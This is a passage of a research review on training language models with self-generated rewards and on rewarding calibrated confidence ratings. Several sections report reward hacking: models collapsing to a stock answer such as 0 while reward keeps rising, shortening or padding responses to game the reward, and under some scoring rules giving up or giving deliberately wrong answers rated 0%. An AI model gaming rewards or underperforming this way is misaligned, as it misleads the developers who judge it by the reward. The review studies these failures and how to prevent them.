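| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

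*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer with rewarding it for matching the true answer, and tested both on problems the model hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, the majority-vote reward at its peak did about as well as the true-answer reward. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance that the true-answer reward gave.

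Other rewards of this kind depend on the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward reasoning in which most intermediate steps already point to the final answer. Trained with this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% using a standard method that relies on true answers and 47.0% without further training.

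### Why these rewards strengthen existing habits

He and colleagues explain the gains as sharpening: the training makes a model's most common answer to each question still more common. Suppose the model gives that answer with probability $p$. If training optimised the majority-vote reward fully while keeping the model close to its previous version, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

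where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and that each round doubles the odds of the more common answer.

| Round | Wrong answer (also the average reward) | Right answer |
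|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| Eventually | 100% | 0% |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to zero, so anyone who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 100%. Over a set of questions, sharpening therefore helps when the most common answer is usually right.

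The table assumes that the more common answer wins every vote. If the model gives only 15 answers, the right one wins about 21% of the votes at the start, and training on those rounds makes the right answer more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of sampling luck from cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. Drawing more answers reduces the effect of luck, but when the most common answer is wrong, it makes that answer win more reliably. The most common answer is wrong much more often on hard questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

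Most rewards from majority voting can be correct even when the vote is wrong, as defenders of the method point out. *TRUER* (2026) describes this as the "lucky hit" effect. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer 10% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. The vote picks the 30% answer. The scattered wrong answers correctly earn zero, so 60% of the rewards are correct. But the only rewarded answer is wrong, so training on this question still makes it more common.

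To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. On 22, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

They also found that training on one problem could correct the model's answers to others. When they trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest reward mostly went to wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

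### Rise and collapse

Longer training undoes the gains. A study by He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it matched or beat a model trained with true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied four training settings across five reward methods, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

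The methods fail in different ways:

| Reward | How training fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Intuitor's certainty measure | Accuracy declines slowly |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses become too short |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Responses repeat themselves |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response has a probability of 0.00003, so cutting the reasoning short raises the reward. Average uncertainty doesn't penalise length, but once a phrase has appeared several times, the model is nearly certain of the next repetition, so padding the response with copies lowers the average.

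A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can earn the maximum reward by always giving the same one. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO experiment, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model still correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the model's other attempts had also ended in 0.

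Developers can avoid the collapse by stopping training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the version that does best. This still requires an answer key, but a much smaller one.

### When training stays stable

Surprisingly, training on more problems can lead to collapse. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Repetition can't be the cause, since the model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest set, which stayed stable, and only about 38 times in the set of 512.

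Training on a small set of problems can help even when the votes are wrong. The researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, every vote on these problems was wrong, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems. It may not have learned anything from the votes, because other researchers have found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

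Training on a small test set is therefore one of the safer uses of these methods. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a school competition, its accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling. It also improved on AIME 2024, which it wasn't trained on.

Whether and when training collapses also depends on the initial model. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200 on the full DAPO set, but a model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable throughout. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and a version with further training on worked examples lasted longer. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. For this reason, He and colleagues propose a short run with majority voting as a low-compute way to choose a model for further training.

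### Why more problems make collapse more likely

Making a model's most likely answer to each question even likelier can't explain why it ends up answering 0 to everything, since 0 wasn't its most likely answer to most questions at the start. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on what the questions have in common.

Imagine $N$ problems with two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". For problem $i$, the log-odds of answering "plus" are

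$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ is a general lean towards "plus" that affects every problem, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If the model votes among three answers and says "plus" with probability $p$, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

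This push moves the model towards whichever answer it already gives more often. It is zero when the model gives each answer 50% of the time, strongest when the split is about 79% to 21%, and weak again when the model almost always gives the same answer.

Suppose half the problems lean towards "plus" and half towards "minus", so their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance moves $v$ slightly towards "plus", the problems leaning that way push harder and the others push less, so $v$ moves further. This continues as long as most problems are undecided, with $p$ between 21% and 79%. Once most are more settled than that, their combined push opposes the shift.

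The outcome is a race between the problems and the shared lean. Training changes $u_i$ only when it uses problem $i$, whereas every problem changes $v$. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, which gives the shared lean more time to grow. Ding estimates the number of problems above which collapse occurs as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, $a$ is the size of the problems' initial log-odds, and $F^\star$ is the strongest possible push. Doubling the strength of the shared lean makes the critical number about four times smaller.

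In simulations where the model initially gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, the critical number was about 536 for one value of $\lambda$. Above it, the average reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Models that began with enough confidence in their answers never collapsed.

Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version had to reverse its answer whenever the groups swapped places, so it couldn't lean towards one answer overall. This version never collapsed, but the collapse returned when Ding added a shared lean back. This is good evidence that the lean causes the collapse in this network.

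The theory was worse at predicting individual cases. Its predictions from the initial network were right 71% of the time, no better than predicting collapse every time. One network that it predicted wouldn't collapse did so in 17 of 42 runs. Rewarding a balance between the two answers also kept the network from giving the same answer every time, but it didn't preserve accuracy, because the network settled on another rule unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so the match with He and colleagues' threshold is suggestive but unproven.

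### The case that wrong votes cancel out

Sharpening also doesn't explain some of the early gains. If training only made the model give its most common answer to each question more often, accuracy couldn't exceed the share of questions on which that answer was right before training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that share was 66.4%, but the model answered 83.4% of questions correctly after training.

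Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the explanation is how training combines many questions. Each update adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to the entire model. In the Qwen3 models they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong votes do serious harm only if many of them push the model in the same direction.

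If $B$ adjustments have a typical size $s$ and an average alignment $\bar\rho$ (the average cosine between pairs), the length of their sum satisfies

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Bigr\|^2 = B s^2\bigl[1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\bigr].$$

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the adjustments from questions with a correct vote had an alignment of 0.022. Across 256 questions, even this small alignment makes their sum about 2.6 times as long as it would be if the adjustments were unrelated. The errors from wrong votes had almost no alignment, so they mostly cancelled out. On 76 questions with a wrong vote, the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer 82% of the time.

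Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards support this. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the original direction. They then reversed the same share by taking rewards from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. These errors all favoured short responses, so they didn't cancel out, and the update's cosine with the original direction fell to 0.287. When they reversed about 31% this way, the cosine was negative, so the update led away from correct answers.

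Training on votes can correct answers that were wrong at the start, because the errors from wrong votes mostly cancel out. Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training with true answers still worked better than training with votes. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true answers. The comparison of update directions also left out questions on which every response had the same true reward, including questions the model always got wrong, where a vote can only reward a wrong answer.

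These findings are compatible with an eventual collapse. Wilson and colleagues' run covered 5,120 questions in 20 large batches, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A small shared error that hardly affects the first 20 steps could grow into the kind of general lean that Ding describes.

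### Rewards that are harder to inflate

A model's own judgment can be a useful reward when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct in response to a separate prompt, and that verdict served as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model was learning to exploit them, but they partly recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions, that share rose from above 60% to over 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts tested.

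The model can also compare two answers instead of grading each one, since it can't pick both as the better one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents, comparing only attempts that have already passed the software's tests. The model's choices agreed moderately well with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat, but the agents kept improving.

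Self-judgment has also worked on open-ended questions. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), which included questions about medicine and science, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned nearly as much from its own judgments as from those of much larger models. But accurate judgments don't guarantee improvement. *S3Gym* (2026), which has agents score their own steps and learn from the results, found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between the accuracy of the scores and later improvement.

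Votes can also come from a source that doesn't share all of the model's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses answers to reworded versions of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the consensus of other models. Rewarding a small model this way raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when the reward came from its own votes and 5.5 when it came from the correct answers. Other models' votes had no advantage for a seven-billion-parameter model, adding 8.5 points while its own votes added 9.0.

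## Can training make ratings accurate without making answers worse?

A model rewarded based on its ratings of its own answers can get more reward by inflating them. An answer key prevents this because the reward then depends on whether the answer is right. But most training with an answer key gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a model should always guess rather than decline to answer.

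### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has no idea when an obscure composer's birthday was. Replying "I don't know" scores zero, but naming a random day of the year is right about once in 365 attempts, so it scores 0.003 points on average. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that when an abstention counts as an error, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer.

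They mainly criticize the tests that developers use to compare models. Only one of the ten popular tests they examined gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question in SimpleQA and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. When the prompt explained that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed more and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's.

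An old remedy from school exams is to deduct $L$ points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

When a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in the question so the model can adjust. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

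The scoring also determines whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. In the same study, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would count against the safeguard on most leaderboards. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### What a correctness reward does to ratings

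A reward for correctness doesn't depend on the model's ratings, so the argument about guessing doesn't explain why they would change. In practice, the ratings often end up at the top of the scale. Damani and colleagues used such a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that rated every answer 100% would get the same scores.

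Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and conclude that the correctness reward makes calibration worse. Their averages over five sets of competition problems are more mixed:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
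| Token probability, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |

Calibration error (ECE) fell for both signals. Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was near the maximum before and after training, so it came closer to the model's accuracy as the model got more answers right. But training lowered the AUROCs, meaning that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

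Damani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, where training raised accuracy by 23 points, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed.

The reward allows the model's probabilities to narrow but doesn't require it. Ma and colleagues argue that the narrowing is built into the reward, citing their proof that a model earns the maximum by putting all its probability on one correct response. But a model that spread its probability over many correct responses would earn just as much.

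Training on human feedback can raise ratings more directly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that reward models, which stand in for human judges during this training, score answers higher when they state high confidence. Training then rewards the model for sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

### Scoring rules as rewards, and a trap

An obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the rating. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest ratings score best on average, so its negative can serve as a reward:

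$$R = -(q-y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For a fixed answer this works. But the model also chooses the answer. If it has a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60%, it earns on average

$$-\bigl(0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2\bigr) = -0.24.$$

A model trained only for calibration could reply "banana" to a question about the solar system and rate that answer 0%. The rating is perfectly accurate, so the model gets the highest possible reward, which is 0. This training therefore encourages obviously wrong answers.

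Adding 1 point for a right answer changes this. An honest attempt now scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is positive for any chance of success, so trying is always better than giving a deliberately wrong answer. If the Brier penalty counts double, however, the average becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The table shows the average score for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer rated 0% scores 0 in every column.

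| Chance of being right | Brier alone | 1 point + Brier | 1 point + double Brier | 1 point + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

### Training answers and ratings together

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward in the third column, which is 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. They prove that, for any given answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states the answer's true chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers rated this way, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. Both results hold for other proper scoring rules if they are bounded and the bonus for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so no fixed bonus is large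 enough for answers with a very small chance of being right.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
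|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model lost less than a percentage point of accuracy and became almost perfectly calibrated. On the six other sets, which cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone. That is still large enough that answers rated 80% could easily be right only 60% of the time.

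Some of the gain on HotpotQA did not require new training. The token probabilities of the model trained for correctness ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.72, and rescaling could have fixed their poor calibration. On the other question sets, RLCR's ratings ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for the token probabilities. RLCR's ratings also beat a second model of the same size that Damani and colleagues had trained only to judge answers, which reached 0.58.

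The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A variant that first trained on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 gave even better ratings, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.67. But on subjects other than mathematics, it answered only 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model trained for correctness. Damani and colleagues suspect that training on the analyses made it lose other skills.

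Better ratings can also improve the answers. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times, then took a vote among the answers, weighting each by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven question sets, this weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote, picking the most confident answer, or weighting votes by token probability.

The model's ratings of different answers to the same question were less consistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other question sets, and someone who saw only one of the answers couldn't notice this.

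### When models stop trying

For some time, deliberately wrong answers were a theoretical worry. Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allowed them but did not clearly observe them in ordinary question sets. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed the behavior, which they call confidence reward hacking, and worked out which rewards prevent it.

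Let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. Tan and colleagues set three conditions:

1. Higher confidence earns more on right answers and less on wrong ones.
2. Stating the true chance of being right earns the most on average.
3. The average reward for an honest attempt rises with the chance of being right.

The third condition leads to a simple check. An honest attempt earns $E(p) = p f(p) + (1-p)g(p)$. Since the honest rating is already the best one, changing it slightly has almost no effect, and the slope of $E$ is just

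$$E'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

Training therefore rewards a better chance of success as long as a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one with the same rating. By the first condition, the difference between the two rewards is smallest at a rating of 0%, so only that rating needs checking. RLCR just meets the requirement, because right and wrong answers rated 0% both get 0. The Brier score alone and the double Brier penalty both fail, because each gives −1 to a right answer rated 0% and 0 to a wrong one. The logarithmic score also fails, because the loss on a right answer rated 0% is infinite.

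These rewards are closely related to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model took their exam once at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, and answered whenever its stated confidence was above the threshold. If the exam at threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the totals are

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

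for a right and a wrong answer, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets a weak form of their conditions has this structure, apart from a constant bonus. Other weights on the thresholds give other suitable rewards.

They tested the theory mainly on Qwen2.5 3B, with question sets that include a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing and two collections of mathematics problems, DeepMath-103K and BigMath. The table shows accuracy after training, in per cent:

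| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| 1 point + Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| 1 point + double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| 1 point + log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When trained with only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. With the double Brier penalty, it gave 16% fewer right answers to easy HotpotQA questions than with the correctness reward, and 54% fewer to hard ones, as one would expect if it stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

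The incentives don't fully predict when a model gives up. Under the double Brier penalty, giving up gives a higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 50%. On DeepMath the model gave up on easy problems too, although with the correctness reward it could solve 53% of them. On the hard BigMath problems, it kept trying even though its success rate was only 32%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces, so perhaps the model gave up on BigMath too rarely early in training to learn that behaviour. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when the failure occurs to future work.

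A developer might even want some of this behaviour. A penalty of 1 point per error would also produce a 50% threshold, and "Unknown" rated 0% is an honest reply. But an invented name rated 0% earns the same reward as "Unknown" rated 0%, and software that ignores the rating would pass the invented name on.

Meeting the conditions didn't always protect accuracy either. A reward that mixes the Brier and logarithmic scores meets them, but accuracy on the three levels of DeepMath fell to between 23% and 33%, compared with 39% to 53% under the correctness reward. With the other suitable rewards, accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of that under the correctness reward.

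The mixed reward usefully penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance that an answer is correct is 60%, stating 80% reduces the reward by 0.077 points on average, and stating 40% reduces it by 0.038. Under the ordinary Brier score, the penalty is 0.04 in both cases. In most of the experiments, models trained with rewards like the mixed one were less overconfident than models trained with rewards that penalize underconfidence more. Because training rarely produces perfect calibration, a developer might deliberately choose such a reward where confident errors are especially harmful.

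### Separate rewards for answers and ratings

Another way to avoid the trap is to keep the reward for the rating from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model write its answer, then treat that answer as fixed. The model rates it from 0 to 10, and only the rating earns a reward. They use the logarithmic score, cut off near 0 and 1 so that a single confident error can't bring an infinite penalty. A deliberately wrong answer would still get the best score, but the training never reinforces writing one.

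Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, where its ratings initially had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. They report much better calibration after training, including on medical and common-sense questions that weren't part of it. The method doesn't improve the answers, so a developer who also wants to improve the model's reasoning has to do that separately.

Ma and colleagues train a model's answers and ratings at the same time. A special marker divides each response into a reasoning part, which ends with the answer, and a confidence part. Correctness determines the reward for the first part, and the rating's accuracy determines the reward for the second. This training still encourages the model to guess, but it also encourages it to give its guesses low ratings.

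They argue for this separation on the grounds that RLCR makes answers worse. The evidence in mathematics is mixed. On the 2024 AIME competition, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained on correctness alone, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. RLCR was also worse on the 2025 competition but better on the other three sets, and its average across all five was 56.5%, compared with 57.4%. In programming, RLCR's accuracy was lower on all three sets, by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

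With separate rewards, average accuracy in mathematics was 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% the correctness-trained model achieved when it didn't have to state a rating. The ECE was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of their method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258. This is better evidence for the separation than the comparison with RLCR, which also scores ratings differently.

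Ma and colleagues explain the conflict mathematically. They argue that an overconfident model must become less confident to be better calibrated. Confident responses are more often right than doubtful ones, so training that makes confident responses rarer also removes right answers. But the short form of their proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed. An overconfident model also becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises, as happened under the correctness reward. The two goals therefore don't have to conflict, though training one set of weights for both can be difficult in practice.

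Their reward for ratings can also favour an inaccurate rating. It penalises the absolute difference between the rating and a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and the two parts count equally. The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The absolute penalty is lowest on average at the more common target, so the best rating is 80%, not 60%. Tan and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. The good ECE may therefore depend on the mixture and questions used.

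### Learning from rated examples

Developers can also train ratings without reinforcement learning, by showing a model examples of answers with suitable ratings. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, created such examples for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in four steps:

1. The model answers each training question several times.
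2. Software finds the most common answer and the share of attempts that agree with it.
3. The researchers convert this share into a confidence by checking how often answers with that level of agreement are right.
4. The model learns to give the most common answer with that confidence.

The results for GPT-4.1 mini, on new questions from the sets it had trained on and on three unfamiliar sets, were as follows:

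| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

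Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROCs don't come from better answers. Calibration on arithmetic was unusually bad before training, with an ECE of 0.75. That is only possible if the model got at most 25% of the problems right, which suggests it had to answer without writing out its working. On TruthfulQA, the only new set where the ratings were fairly well calibrated to begin with, training made calibration worse.

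Choosing the wrong examples can ruin this kind of training, as Cacioli found with Gemma 3 4B, the small model that had rated nearly everything at 95% or higher. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set the target confidence by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Following a pre-registered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. After this training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

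The model got 963 of the 2,000 questions right every time and 729 wrong every time. The filter removed most of the 729, and with them nearly all the examples of low confidence. Almost every remaining example had a target of 95% or close to it, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% for every question.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled ratings reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own rating. But the trained model used almost only two ratings. Answers it rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it rated 5% were right 22% of the time. These ratings are useful for sorting answers, but as probabilities they are off by about 18 points.

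The model's answers also got worse, with accuracy on trivia falling from 57.2% to 49.7%. Learning false answers can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell just as far with the filtered training data, which contained hardly any false answers. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy seemed to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprising gain from training on 2,000 trivia questions. But the trained model wrote its choices in a new format that required different software to read, so the gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

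### Self-monitoring or a learned table?

A model could learn to give well-calibrated ratings without examining its answers. It might learn that it gets 90% of questions about capital cities right and 30% of questions about minor painters, and use those numbers as its ratings. Cacioli raises this possibility for Gemma because 85% of its training questions were either always or never answered correctly, and Gemma may have been able to tell the two groups apart by the questions' wording alone.

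Ratings that reflect only a question's difficulty can score well. Trained with the correctness reward, Tan and colleagues' model got 63% of the easy HotpotQA questions right, 43% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. If the three levels were equally common, a model that recognised only the level and gave the matching percentage as its rating would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.69. RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA was also 0.69. The match is partly luck, because the models and the mix of questions differ, but it shows that a model can get such a result without any self-monitoring.

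A variant that Ma and colleagues tested gives more direct evidence. The training target for each rating was only the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. This share is the same for every answer to a question, so the training never indicated which attempts had failed. On MATH-500, the resulting ratings still had an AUROC of 0.874, slightly above the full method's 0.861. Information about the individual answer did help on the 2025 AIME problems, where the full method reached 0.951 and the variant 0.836, but that difference is uncertain because there were only 30 problems.

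Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If training taught a model to read a single internal signal of certainty, practice at either rating answers or comparing questions should help with the other, but it mostly didn't. After training on comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings on the three new question sets were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that the model had learned two separate routines. A narrower explanation is that it had learned to use whatever signal it has only in the format it practised.

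Training on both tasks together worked better than training on ratings alone. It raised the average AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's ratings on the new sets from 0.73 to 0.76, and of Llama's from 0.70 to 0.74. But it did not improve Llama's comparisons, so the evidence for a shared signal is weak.

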